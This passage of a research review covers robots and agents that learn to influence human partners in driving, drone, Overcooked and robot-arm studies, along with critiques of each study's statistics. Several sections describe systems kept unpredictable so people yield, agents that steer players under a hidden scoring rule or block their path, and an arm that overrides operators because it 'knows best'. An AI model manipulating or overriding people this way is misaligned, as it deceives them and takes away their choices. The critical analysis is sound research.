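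LILI's inventors trained it alongside partners who responded to it, so the 44% is not a fair measure of LILI as they used it. The comparison mainly shows that a model of the partner is of limited use if the robot has never practised with anyone who adapts. Even the improvement to 68% is uncertain, because LILI isn't among the four designs, of the six retrained, for which Biswas and colleagues list significant gains across test partners. A design with no explicit model of the partner reached 87% after the same training, but the scores aren't directly comparable because each design had its own set of test partners.

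In a harder version, partners differed in which recipes they could make. LILI succeeded 36% of the time and the new method, NestRL, 77%, but only NestRL had trained with adaptive partners. Biswas and colleagues did not test RILI. Their study with 25 people compared NestRL with a method other than LILI, so it doesn't show how LILI would do with human cooks.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested learned latent strategies with a larger group, 119 participants. Its agent achieved higher team scores than two alternatives, and people trusted it more than one of them and found the teamwork more fluent. These results suggest that people like working with an agent that adapts to them, but team scores and ratings can't show whether the agent also changed how people played.

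### Strategies that nobody can read

In both LILI and RILI, a latent strategy is a short list of unlabeled numbers with no fixed meaning. If the encoder flipped the sign of every number and the other networks adjusted to match, the robot would behave the same way. Researchers could look for patterns afterwards, such as a number that rises whenever a striker is about to aim left. But the robot only needs to predict the shot, so the numbers may be the same whether the striker thinks the robot is weak on that side or is bored with aiming right.

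A designer therefore can't tell what the robot is leading a person to believe, check whether that belief is true, or forbid the robot from encouraging a false one. Tian and colleagues' internal models at least make those checks possible in principle. Training also doesn't encourage LILI and RILI to track anything about the person unless it helps predict the robot's own rewards and states. The robot may never detect that a tower builder is getting frustrated if they keep building the right tower.

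RILI's other main limitation is that it assumes a person's rule stays the same for at least the four rounds RILI uses to identify that rule. Both studies with blocks made this easier by asking people to keep to one rule. RILI also treats a change of rule as a random event, so it can't plan to avoid one. Sagheb and colleagues remove that restriction in their wider framework, which treats both methods as special cases.

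## Robots that keep their influence by staying hard to predict

In the 36-encounter driving study, people gradually stopped yielding to a car that kept repeating the same manoeuvres. In response, Sagheb and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robots be deliberately hard to predict, because a person who can't tell what a robot will do can't plan around it. In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues built this idea into a general framework for how people adapt to robots over many encounters.

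### Two levels of change in the person

The framework describes the person with two hidden quantities. The first, z, is their latent strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the rule by which they change strategy, such as "slow down if the car merges in front of me, otherwise speed up". (Schwarting and colleagues used the same letter for an unrelated angle.) If s is the physical state, each step works like this:

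- the person's action depends on s and z
- next z = g(s, both agents' actions, z, φ)
- next φ = h(s, both agents' actions, φ)

The second line covers a driver who becomes more defensive after a merge. The third covers a driver who stops reacting this way after many merges.

One of the framework's simulations shows why the third line matters. The simulated driver began as a follower, who responds to the car's moves. If the car merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver became a leader, who moves first and expects the car to respond. After a crash, the driver became a follower again.

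Suppose that merging earns the car 2 points against a follower and loses it 1 point against a leader, while holding back earns nothing. A car that merges every time earns 8 points in the first four encounters. By then the driver has become a leader, so the car loses a point in each later encounter and has −8 points after 20. A car that merges every second time never exceeds three merges in six, so the driver remains a follower and the car finishes with 20 points. A planner with a static human model can't find this policy, because in its model the fifth merge works as well as the first.

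Over 100 simulated encounters per driver, the car using the framework held drivers back more than a Stackelberg car did, had fewer collisions and earned a higher reward. However, its model allowed for exactly the two roles that the simulated driver switched between. The result therefore shows that having the right model helps, but the simulation didn't test whether real drivers fit that model.

### Planning when the person is partly hidden

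The robot can see where everyone is but not the person's strategy or rule. A planning problem with both visible and hidden parts is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a kind of POMDP. If a driver who used to brake for merges speeds up instead, the robot gives more weight to the possibility that the driver's rule has changed.

The robot then chooses actions based on how they will affect the cars' positions, the driver's strategy and rule, and its own knowledge. Exact solutions are rarely possible, so Sagheb and colleagues used an algorithm that samples possible futures and picks the action that does best on average.

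Computation grows quickly as the problem gets larger. Each extra person adds another z and another φ, and the researchers leave open how a robot should simplify the problem when it deals with several people at once.

### How earlier methods follow from the framework

Sagheb and colleagues derive the two main earlier approaches by simplifying this problem.

Removing φ and setting z equal to the robot's own planned path gives the Stackelberg planners. Because the robot knows its plan, no hidden variable remains, and the problem reduces to finding the best path given the person's best reply. In the full framework, people observe only what the robot has already done, but this derivation must assume they also see its next moves. Fisac and colleagues had already questioned that assumption for all but very short plans.

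Latent-strategy methods such as LILI and RILI can be derived by holding φ constant and assuming that the robot will learn everything hidden from it at the next step. Under that assumption, the robot has no reason to act in order to learn, so it makes its best guess about the person and plans as if the guess were correct.

The researchers compared the framework with Parekh and Losey's version of RILI in a simulated chase, an overtaking task and a task in which a robot arm tried to reach for the same object as a person. Each test used 50 simulated people, who changed their rules over the course of 100 encounters. The framework influenced them more often in all three tasks (p < .001 for each). In the chase, it trapped its target at the top of the circle. Parekh and Losey's latent-strategy method had to relearn each partner's pattern whenever the rule changed.

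### A reward for keeping people uncertain

Sagheb and colleagues developed a simpler "one-step" version for a drone that had to choose its actions in real time. The robot assumes that it will learn what the person wants, and what the person thinks the robot wants, after two steps instead of one. So for one step it must consider how its behaviour will change the person's beliefs.

The robot then maximises a reward with two parts:

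total = task reward + λ × uncertainty in the person's next belief about the robot's goals

The uncertainty is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two possibilities, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when the person is certain. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much task reward the robot will give up to keep the person uncertain.

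To work out the second part, the robot needs a rule for how people learn about its goals. The version that Sagheb and colleagues published in 2022 assumes that people reason as follows:

new belief in a goal ∝ old belief × exp(reward the robot's behaviour would earn under that goal)

The symbol ∝ means that the person rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose someone thinks a drone is equally likely to be careful (giving way early) or bold (giving way only at the last moment). Suppose also that giving way early scores 1 point more under the careful goal than under the bold one, and that giving way late scores 1 point less.

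| What the person has seen | Belief that the drone is careful | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| Gave way early once | 73% | 0.84 bits |
| Gave way early twice | 88% | 0.53 bits |
| Gave way early three times | 95% | 0.28 bits |
| Gave way early twice, then late | 73% | 0.84 bits |

At the third crossing, giving way late leaves the person 0.56 bits more uncertain than giving way early. If giving way late lowers the drone's task reward by 0.3 points, the drone will still do it whenever λ is above about 0.53. A drone with a lower λ gives way early again and becomes easier to predict.

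The 2022 paper compared this bonus with adding random noise to a car's movements. The researchers tested both methods on five kinds of simulated driver, including two trained to imitate how real people behaved in their first and last encounters with the Stackelberg car. The bonus slowed every kind of driver more than noise did.

Robot designers usually try to make a robot's intentions easy to read. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that they propose the opposite, writing that robots may "mislead humans" to maintain influence. The bonus rewards the robot for keeping people in doubt, rather than for giving them any particular false belief. But the drone does try to avoid collisions, so keeping people unsure about this stops them from learning something true. Whether that is manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires a false belief or only a hidden aim.

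### The drone study

Eleven people from the Virginia Tech community, ten of them men, walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower. On each trip, a drone flew across their path at a right angle. The drone earned reward for flying forwards quickly and lost 10 points for a collision. If the person insisted on going first, the drone had to reverse to make room. Each person crossed paths 25 times with the one-step drone and 25 times with a Stackelberg drone.

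The Stackelberg drone always gave way at the same distance, while the one-step drone switched at random between a larger and a smaller distance. The one-step drone spent significantly less time reversing over the 25 crossings (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001), which Sagheb and colleagues take as evidence that people yielded to it more consistently.

The reported test makes this result look more certain than it is. It has 327 degrees of freedom, whereas a comparison that counts each person once would have 10 and one that counts every pair of crossings would have 274. The reported 327 is also far too high for a test that accounts for the similarity among each person's crossings.

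Time spent reversing is a flawed measure because it depends on the drone's rule as well as on the person's behavior. A drone that waits until someone is close before giving way may reverse less even if people walk as they did before. Testing a third drone that always gave way at the smaller distance would have shown how much of the improvement came from unpredictability and how much came from giving way later.

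The study is also weak evidence that unpredictability stops influence from fading. The Stackelberg drone reversed for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (t(10) = −1.45, p = .09). That p-value fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .18. The one-step drone may have had most of its advantage from the first crossing.

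A person could also learn that the one-step drone backs off in both of its settings if they keep walking. The drone's bonus does not account for this kind of learning. Someone who insists on going first often enough may stop caring which setting they face, much as a driver can learn that a cautious car always brakes. Twenty-five crossings in a laboratory may be too few for this to happen.

The drone could have checked its assumptions against how people moved. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) asked 102 people online to steer a character past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased them. The researchers told people beforehand which kind of robot they would meet, then tried to infer which kind it was from people's moves alone. The moves carried information about what people believed, although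 the inferences could be noisy. A drone could treat a wide detour as a sign that the person was unsure whether the drone would stop.

### The driving study

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the full framework with 20 college-age people from Virginia Tech, 16 of them men, who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants met three driverless cars in random order: the Stackelberg car, the same car with random noise added to its movements, and a car that planned with the framework. Each person met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection.

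In both settings, people drove a shorter distance with the framework's car than with either of the others (p < .001), and the framework's car earned more reward. At the intersection, it also had fewer collisions than the other two. On the highway, it had about as many collisions as the noisy car (p = .87).

After interacting with each car, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether its response was predictable and whether they had changed their inputs because of what it was doing. They found the framework's car harder to predict than the Stackelberg car (p < .05) or the noisy car (p < .001). They also felt they changed their own driving more with it than with either of the others (p < .05 for both).

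These ratings are consistent with the idea that a robot keeps its influence by being hard to predict, but the framework's car had no uncertainty bonus. All three cars had the same reward as the car in the 36-encounter study. The framework's car may have seemed unpredictable because it acted on its changing estimate of the driver, so two encounters that looked alike to the driver could go differently. The researchers report no ratings for the drone, which did have the bonus. So neither study shows that rewarding a robot for people's uncertainty makes them uncertain, or that people yield because they are uncertain.

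The ratings suggest that unpredictable movements are different from an unpredictable plan. The noisy car still merged even if it wobbled, and drivers found ways around it as they did around the Stackelberg car. The drivers' feeling that they changed their inputs more is harder to interpret. The car may have influenced them as intended, or they may have needed more corrections to stay safe around a car they couldn't predict.

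The statistics for the driving have the same weakness as in the drone study. The tests have 599 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to treating all 600 trials (20 people with 30 trials each) as independent. The tests on the ratings have 19, which corresponds to one observation per person. The driving tests also compare averages over all the trials. The paper reports no test of early trials against late ones, so the claim that only the framework's car kept its influence to the end rests on plots and example paths.

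The car's goal limits how far the result applies to real traffic. Sagheb and colleagues describe the aim as safe, defensive driving, but the car benefited whenever participants slowed down, and the participants were worse off for it. A car carrying passengers to a destination would benefit much less from slowing other drivers, and might lose more by confusing them.

### What unpredictability costs

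The 2025 survey didn't ask whether people trusted the cars or felt comfortable near them. Mun and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the 2025 framework, now argue that unpredictable robots erode trust and leave smaller safety margins. Their own controller treats influence and trust as competing costs:

belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The influence cost rises when the driver sees the car as easy to exploit, and the trust cost rises when the car behaves erratically. Setting β to 1 makes the car optimize only for influence, while setting it to 0 makes it optimize only for trust. At any setting, the car must also meet a separate requirement for completing its immediate task.

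Mun and colleagues report that, in repeated lane merges, their controller performed about as well as controllers that rely on unpredictability, and that people trusted it significantly more. If this holds up, a robot may not need to hide its goals to keep its influence. A driver who is sure a car will take its turn has as much reason to yield as one who can't predict what the car will do.

### A learner that corrects what people think of it

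An agent that models what people believe about it can also use that model to correct their beliefs. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a software learner with a second-order theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to work out what someone thinks another mind believes. The learner tracks what its human teacher thinks it knows, and tells the teacher when they seem to be wrong about this.

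Incentives explain much of the difference between the learner and the drone. A teacher who knows what the learner has understood can choose better examples, so accurate beliefs help both of them. But a pedestrian who knows that the drone will back off can walk first, which delays the drone. Neither study tested an agent that corrects people's beliefs when doing so lowers its own reward.

In Callaghan and colleagues' study, participants taught the learner a rule by sorting cards into two bins. The cards varied in colour, fill, number and shape, with three values of each. One possible rule puts red cards in the first bin, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. There are 24 such rules. After each card the learner made a statement about the rule, and participants ended the session once they believed the learner knew it.

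The researchers expected two biases to interfere with teaching. Teachers might keep showing typical cards, such as red and blue ones, when a different card would rule out an alternative. They might also expect the learner to talk about the rule they had in mind, and misread its other remarks. The learner keeps several models of its teacher, each assuming different strengths of these biases, and gives more weight to the models that best predict the teacher's choices.

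By default, the learner states something it is unsure about. When it detects a large enough gap between what it knows and what the teacher seems to think it knows, it says what the teacher appears to be teaching, then names an alternative it can't yet rule out. For example, it might say that the teacher seems to be teaching a rule about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill.

Thirty-five people took part in person. The analysis covers 30 of them, because three misunderstood the task and the software failed for two. Each person taught three learners. Two were comparison learners with no model of the teacher, but like the third, they sometimes made two statements instead of one. One did so when the full model would have detected a mistaken belief, and the other did so at random. This design separates the effect of the extra statement's timing from the effect of its content.

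The main measure was how informative each card was compared with the best card available:

- After a single statement, people chose more informative cards with the full learner than with the random-timing learner (p < .0006). The learner that shared the full model's timing also did better than the random one (p < .025), so good timing seems to help on its own.
- After two statements, people chose more informative cards with the full learner than with the matched-timing learner (p < .0025) or the random one (p < .003). The content of its feedback therefore seems to help as well. For this comparison the researchers left out the random learner's earliest rounds, when informative cards are plentiful and would have flattered its score.

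The tests count each person once per learner, which makes them more trustworthy than those in the drone and driving studies. The evidence that better cards led to faster teaching is weaker:

| Outcome | All three learners | Full learner against matched-timing learner |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to end the session too early | p < .100 | p < .065 |
| Cards placed before the session ended | p < .082 | p < .044 |
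| Surplus cards, thinking time, session length | No significant difference | Not applicable |

The p-value of .044 is below the usual threshold of .05, but the overall test that preceded it was not significant. Callaghan and colleagues also measured more than a dozen outcomes, so a few borderline results are likely by chance. They suggest that the task was too simple to reveal larger differences, since many people found a good way to teach whichever learner they had.

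People rated the full learner's feedback as more useful, giving it an average of 3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the other two (p < .005 for both comparisons). They were no more confident in what it had understood and did not find it more pleasant to teach. Many wrote that the three learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart, although the full learner had led them to teach better.

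## Steering a teammate in a cooking game from recorded play

LILI and RILI learned to steer a partner by playing thousands of rounds with them. Few people would play that many, and an untrained robot in a real kitchen could hurt someone. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to influence people using only recordings of people playing with each other. They tested this in Overcooked, a cooking game that many researchers use to study cooperation between people and AI agents.

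### The shared kitchen

In 2019, Micah Carroll and others introduced a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked for research. Two cooks move around a kitchen drawn as a grid. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to a serving counter. At each step, a cook can move one square, interact with whatever is in front of them, or stand still. Both cooks receive the same reward for each soup and try to deliver as many as they can before time runs out.

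Every soup needs all of these jobs done, so one cook's habits can slow both cooks down. Suppose one cook stands beside the serving counter and the other beside the onions. If the first cook keeps crossing the kitchen to fetch onions, finished soup sits in the pot. Hong and colleagues note that people in this game tend to do the next available job and rarely try to change what their partner is doing, so a pair can keep a poor division of labour for a whole game. An agent that treats its partner's habits as fixed can only work around them.

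### Learning without new trials

Offline reinforcement learning finds a policy from a fixed set of recorded steps, without trying anything out during training. Each record lists a state, an action, the reward and the next state. From these the agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = reward now + γ × value of the next state

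As in LILI, γ makes later rewards count for less. The value of the next state can come from a different recording, which lets the method join pieces of separate games.

Suppose a soup is worth 10 points if the agent's partner delivers it. In the recordings, a plate lay on the counter beside a cook ten times, and six of those times the cook picked it up and served the soup. Ignoring the delay before serving, having a plate beside the partner is therefore worth about 6 points. In one recording, a cook who had picked up a plate by mistake put it down beside their partner. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, putting the plate there is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points. If fetching another onion is worth 4, the agent puts down the plate. It has found a way to influence its partner even though no recorded cook passed a plate on purpose. An agent that only imitated the recordings would put the plate there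 about as rarely as people did.

Hong and colleagues call this "stitching". It relies on the Markov condition, because it assumes that a cook will treat a plate the same way however it got there. Real people might ignore a plate that a partner has pushed towards them, or be more likely to take it as a hint.

Fixed recordings also cause a problem with actions that nobody took. The agent may overestimate such an action, and with no new trials it never discovers the error. Hong and colleagues therefore used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training:

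penalty = α × (soft maximum of Q over all actions − Q of the recorded action)

The soft maximum is a smooth approximation of the highest value. Reducing the penalty lowers the estimates for untried actions relative to the estimates for actions that people took, and α sets how strongly. The agent can still combine recorded actions in new sequences, but it has little reason to try an action that nobody took in a similar state.

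### Passing a plate

Hong and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing 20 games of 1,200 steps each under the usual rules. In five more games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. The other player didn't know this, and the confusion gave the agent more varied behaviour to learn from.

They then changed the scoring. In a kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. In another, Forced Coordination, a soup earned double if it contained only tomatoes. They could recalculate the reward for every recorded step under the new rules, so they didn't need new recordings.

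Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. One comparison agent imitated all the recordings and another imitated the ten best games. A third learned without the recordings by practising with simulated partners, a method called Fictitious Co-Play. According to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, the people did not know about the bonuses. The offline agent averaged 220 points when human deliveries earned double, about 50% more than the best alternative. In the tomato task it averaged 165 points, about twice the best alternative's score.

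In one game, the agent put a plate near its partner and left to collect ingredients for the next soup. The partner, who was carrying an onion, put it down and plated the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found no example of this manoeuvre, although its separate parts did appear.

Higher scores don't prove that the agent changed people's behaviour, since it may have just cooked better. Teams scored far more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign of improving coordination, but any team scores less at the beginning because the pots start empty.

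Counting who delivered each soup and comparing the counts between agents would be a more direct test. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports such a count from a study in which people played Overcooked with an AI partner that could do most of the task alone. People's share of the deliveries grew over successive episodes, with no observable change in the team's performance. People may therefore take on more of the deliveries over time even when the team gains nothing from it. In the task that doubled the reward for human deliveries, that increase would look like successful steering.

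### Changing a habit

An agent can affect what its partner does next by placing a plate well, but to get the partner to stop using onions for the rest of the game, it has to change the partner's latent strategy. It also has to detect when it has succeeded, so that it can stop guarding the onions and make soup.

Hong and colleagues added an encoder like LILI's, but theirs updates its eight numbers throughout the game, using the last four states. Its decoder predicts the partner's next move. Training discourages sudden jumps in the numbers, on the assumption that people's strategies usually change gradually. The agent's policy and Q estimates use these numbers, so the estimated value of blocking the onions can be high while the partner is heading for them and then fall once the partner turns to tomatoes.

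Because Q includes later rewards, the agent can also accept a short-term loss. For example, an ordinary soup might earn 10 points and a tomato-only soup 20. If blocking means the team makes one fewer ordinary soup, the team recovers those 10 points the first time it makes a tomato-only soup instead of an ordinary one, and gains 10 points each time after that.

For this experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games in each of two new kitchens, Open Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, where cooks can get in each other's way. One player knew that tomato soups earned double, while the other knew only that they lacked some information. These recordings therefore included deliberate attempts at influence, unlike those in the first experiment. Hong and colleagues leave open whether one agent could both invent a way to influence people and use it to change their habits.

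The same ten people played with the new agents. The agent with the encoder learned to block its partner's way to the onions and return to its own work once the partner seemed to be going for tomatoes. Science News reports that inferring the partner's strategy raised scores by roughly 50% on average. The agent also did better than a version of LILI adapted to recorded data and an agent that received the same history but had no separate estimate of the partner's strategy.

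To check that people had changed, Hong and colleagues paired every agent with a scripted cook that always picked up onions. All the agents scored about the same, so the new agent wasn't simply a better cook. But the scripted cook's strategy never varied, so the encoder had nothing useful to infer. With people, the agent might have done better by adjusting to changes in their play that it hadn't caused. Recording how often people went for onions before, during and after the blocking would have distinguished between the two explanations. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist at the University of Southern California who was not involved, told Science News that he wished the paper had better documented how the method changed people's behaviour.

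Hong and colleagues describe this as long-term influence, but they measured it within single games of 400 steps. Nobody knows whether the players still avoided onions in their next game.

### A rule only the agent knows

The driverless cars in earlier sections gained when the human driver slowed down and lost points. In Overcooked, the players share a score, so a successful nudge helps the person too. This removes the objection that the agent gains at the person's expense, but it doesn't settle whether the steering is legitimate.

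The human play that Hong and colleagues call suboptimal was suboptimal only under a scoring rule they kept from the players. Cooking onions is not a mistake for someone who believes all soups are worth the same. A one-sentence explanation would probably have helped more than any amount of blocking, but the agent could not speak.

Although the steering improves the team's results, keeping the rule secret also limits what the person can learn. At best they learn to avoid onions without knowing why. If the bonus later moved to onion soup, that habit would lower their score. Hong and colleagues say that such agents could act as coaches, but warn that an agent with the wrong objective would steer people towards worse decisions. They recommend building agents that account for their own uncertainty.

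The two strategies also leave the person with different amounts of choice, since a cook can ignore a plate on the counter but can't walk through an agent blocking the way. Carroll told Science News that blocking could be seen as a form of coercion. He said the field has yet to give people a way to tell a system which kinds of influence they accept, for example that it may argue for a strategy but not force it on them.

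### Practising with partners that adapt

The people in Hong and colleagues' recordings were responding to other people, so the agent had no examples of how anyone would respond to an AI agent. NestRL, which Biswas and colleagues introduced in February 2026, uses no human recordings and trains with simulated partners that adapt. In their recipe-matching version of Overcooked, each cook controls half of the ingredients. Training has three stages:

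1. The researchers write simple cooks that each always make one recipe.
2. A group of learners trains with these cooks, and each learner works out how to adjust to whichever cook it meets. The researchers then freeze the learners: they still adjust to a partner during play, but the way they adjust no longer changes.
3. The final agent trains with the frozen learners, so it learns how its own moves change theirs.

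Freezing the learners prevents the agent and its partners from developing private signals. When two agents trained together and both kept changing, they succeeded every time with each other but only 19% of the time with unfamiliar partners.

The learners from the second stage had learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes. The final agent learned to commit first, which it did in 79.6% of episodes with adaptive partners it had not encountered before. When it led, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the agent's recipe 84% of the time. The agent was not significantly more successful when it led than when it followed (p = .15).

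When each partner could make only some of the recipes, the agent instead picked up one ingredient and held it while the partner responded. Partners who could use that ingredient picked up a matching or related one after a median of 12 steps, while the others took 29 steps to pick up something they could use. The agent's first choice suited the partner 87% of the time, probably because it had often played earlier episodes with the same partner. After an unsuitable choice, it switched in 61% of episodes. It succeeded in 21% of the episodes where it switched and in none where it didn't, so it often detected the mismatch too late.

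Biswas and colleagues also tested an agent built on the language model GPT-6.1, without training it on the game. It did better than NestRL when partners could make every recipe (89% against 82%) but far worse when they couldn't (33% against 77%). Choosing a recipe for a willing partner seems much easier than finding out what that partner can do.

### NestRL with human partners

Twenty-five people recruited online then played two five-episode rounds with NestRL and two with PACE, an agent trained only with partners that never adapted. The people knew all the recipes and earned a bonus of about 63 cents for each round in which every dish arrived on time. Every recipe was worth the same, so a person lost nothing by following the agent's choice.

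| Measure | NestRL | PACE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a successful delivery | 79.6% | 52.0% | .024 |
| "The agent adapted its behavior to coordinate with me" (1–7) | 4.42 | 2.56 | .018 |
| The agent was proactive (1–7) | 4.24 | 2.92 | .071 |
| How rushed the person felt (1–7) | 4.92 | 6.64 | .001 |

The tests count each person once. Deliveries also increased over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and the difference between these trends was significant (p = .008). NestRL and PACE share most of their design, so much of NestRL's advantage probably comes from practising with partners that adapt.

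Biswas and colleagues analysed who chose the recipe first for simulated partners, but not for people. The improvement over a round could have come from the agent learning each person's preferences, from people learning to follow the agent, or both. If NestRL led people as often as it led its simulated partners, many of the people who praised it for adapting to them were following its lead.

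## A robot arm that teaches people how it moves

The cooking agents tried to change what their partners did, whether or not the partners understood why. In 2023, Tian and colleagues built a robot arm that tries to correct its operator's beliefs about how it moves. A new operator would learn this through practice anyway, but the researchers wanted to know whether the arm could shorten that practice by choosing what the operator sees.

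The method combines a formula for how people act on their beliefs, a neural network that predicts how those beliefs change, and a planner that includes those beliefs in the state it plans over.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

The operator has a goal and an internal model, θ, of how the arm moves. They plan as if θ were correct, so they usually choose commands that would work well if it were:

probability of a command ∝ exp(total reward the person expects from it, given θ)

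Under this formula, a command that the person expects to earn 1 point less than another is 37% as likely. An operator who steers badly may therefore be making sensible choices based on a mistaken idea of how the arm moves.

The formula assumes that people never experiment. A real beginner may wiggle the arm just to see how it responds, and the formula would treat that as a poor attempt to reach the goal.

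### Working backwards from commands to beliefs

Nobody can record a person's beliefs about an arm directly. Tian and colleagues instead record people's commands as they use an unfamiliar robot, then adjust the neural network until the beliefs it predicts make those commands as probable as possible. The quantity to maximise is:

sum over all steps of log P(person's command | state, θ at that step)

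The network outputs θ at each step, based on the person's starting beliefs and everything they have seen and done since. The fitting process also estimates the starting beliefs.

In general, this problem is too hard to solve. To calculate how probable a command is under some belief, the researchers must first work out the best way to control the arm if that belief were true. The belief changes at every step, so each step poses a new planning problem. If a one-minute recording has ten steps a second, one pass through it requires solving 600 planning problems. Fitting the network also requires knowing how a small change in belief would change the person's choices.

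The researchers made the problem manageable by simplifying the operator's task. They assumed that the operator thinks of the arm as a linear system with quadratic costs:

- next position = A × position + B × command
- cost of each step = Q × position² + R × command²

Here position means distance from the goal, and A, B, Q and R are matrices when there are several directions of movement. The best command is a fixed multiple of the distance from the goal, and the Riccati equation, a standard equation in control engineering, gives the multiple. The probabilities of other commands form a bell curve around the best one, so the researchers can calculate exactly what they are and how the curve shifts when the belief changes.

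For example, suppose an arm is 10 units from its goal, A, Q and R are all 1, and each unit of command moves the arm B units. An operator who believes B is 1 will most likely give a command of 6.2. One who believes B is 0.5 expects a weaker response and will most likely give a command of 7.8. If an operator's commands from that distance start near 7.8 and later fall to near 6.2, the method infers that the operator has learned the arm is more responsive than they thought.

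The network is a transformer, a design for processing sequences that is also used in most language models. It takes in each state, command and resulting state, and outputs the person's next internal model.

### Planning what the learner sees

The planner can now predict how a movement will change both the arm's position and the operator's beliefs. Tian and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on simulated interactions, in which the fitted network modeled how the operator learns.

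The arm carries out a blend of the two sets of commands, half from the person and half from the robot. This lets the robot change how the arm seems to respond. When its aim is to teach, its reward at each step is:

reward = −(error in the person's internal model)² − (executed command − person's command)²

The robot loses points while the person is wrong and whenever it alters their command. The reward doesn't measure performance on the task, so the robot will push the arm off the desired path if doing so teaches the person enough.

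A simplified example shows why this leads the robot to exaggerate. Suppose that the arm lags by 1 unit and that the operator starts out believing it doesn't lag at all. After each movement, the operator shifts their estimate 30% of the way towards the lag they saw. The robot loses d² points for adding d units to the visible lag. The best plan then adds about 32% of the operator's remaining error to the visible lag at each step.

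| Movement | Estimate after practising alone | Lag the teaching robot shows | Estimate after being taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.07 | 0.87 |

The exaggeration fades without any instruction to stop, because correcting a small error is worth less than correcting a large one.

### Teaching simulated operators

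Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated operators, whose beliefs they could check. In one task, the operator had to keep a descending spacecraft upright while learning how strongly its engine turned it. In the other, the operator guided a seven-joint arm along a path while learning how responsive the arm was and how far a faulty motor made it lag. Some operators learned by the gradient rule, and others were threshold learners, who ignore small surprises.

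For each task, the researchers fitted the network to 50 recordings in which the robot acted at random. As training raised the probability that the network assigned to the operators' commands, its predictions of their beliefs also became more accurate. The test favoured the method because the simulated operators chose commands the way the method assumes.

The teaching robot corrected operators' beliefs significantly faster than no intervention or random disturbances did. It performed about as well as a robot that knew the true learning rule. With the spacecraft, it stopped intervening even for threshold learners once their models were nearly right, which it didn't do with the arm.

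### Changing what people want

In a second set of simulations, the operator understood the arm but wanted something that the robot judged to be a mistake. In one task, the operator had to put an object in one of three trays and hadn't noticed that only one had room. In the other, they wanted to move the arm straight to a cup, although the grasp was more likely to succeed if the arm came down on it from above. Tian and colleagues assumed that the robot "knows best" which tray or path will work.

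The robot lost points for distance from the right tray, or for departing from the better way of moving, and also for effort and for changing the person's commands. This time, its reward had no term for the person's internal model, but the robot still pushed people towards its preferred goal because people who share that goal need less correction later.

Suppose a robot loses 4 points for each step it overrides the operator and 3 for each step it lets them head for a full tray. A robot with a static human model predicts that the disagreement will continue whatever it does, so it gives way and loses 30 points over ten steps. If three steps of overriding would change the operator's mind, a robot that models learning will override for those three steps and lose 12 points, after which it can follow the operator's own commands to the right tray.

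The simulated robots behaved in much the same way. The robot that modelled learning intervened more at the start, then helped less and achieved a lower task cost overall. The robot with the static model clashed with the operator for a while, then carried out their commands unchanged.

This is more troubling because the simulated operators, whether they learned by the gradient rule or by Bayesian updating, treated the arm's blended movements as evidence about what they themselves should want. Suppose an operator gives tray A an 80% chance of being the right goal, and trays B and C 10% each. The robot pushes the arm towards B, and each movement is four times as probable if B is the right goal as it is if A or C is. After two movements, the operator gives B a 64% chance, so their goal has changed even though they haven't found out that A is full.

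Tian and colleagues note that these operators could also be described as keeping a fixed aim and changing only their subgoals. Someone who wants to put an object wherever it fits would presumably be glad to use the tray with room. But a robot that represents only the choice of tray can't distinguish that person from someone with a good reason to choose A. The planner would also push just as hard if the robot's sensors were wrong about which tray was full. The researchers tested none of this with people, so it is unknown whether a real operator would change their goal because the arm kept drifting elsewhere.

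Other researchers use influence to find out what people want. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) is designed to adapt when a person changes goals partway through a shared task. It chooses actions that would help with only a few of the person's possible goals, because the person's response then reveals more about their goal than if the action helped with all of them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) extends the idea to competitive robots. This use is less clearly benign, since a competing robot could use what it learns against the person.

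### The study with people

For the user study, Tian and colleagues returned to teaching people about the arm itself. Participants moved a seven-joint arm parallel to a tabletop by pointing with an index finger in front of a webcam. They had to reach four goals in turn, tracing a diamond. After people had practised with the normal arm, the researchers used software to make it behave like two new robots, one biased in the x direction and one in the y direction.

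Twelve people who learned to control the arm without help supplied the data for fitting the network. Ten others took part in the test. Each used one of the biased robots with teaching and the other without, and the order varied. They made three attempts of about a minute in each condition, and practised with the normal arm again between conditions to reset their expectations. Everyone in both groups was between 18 and 34 and had a technical background.

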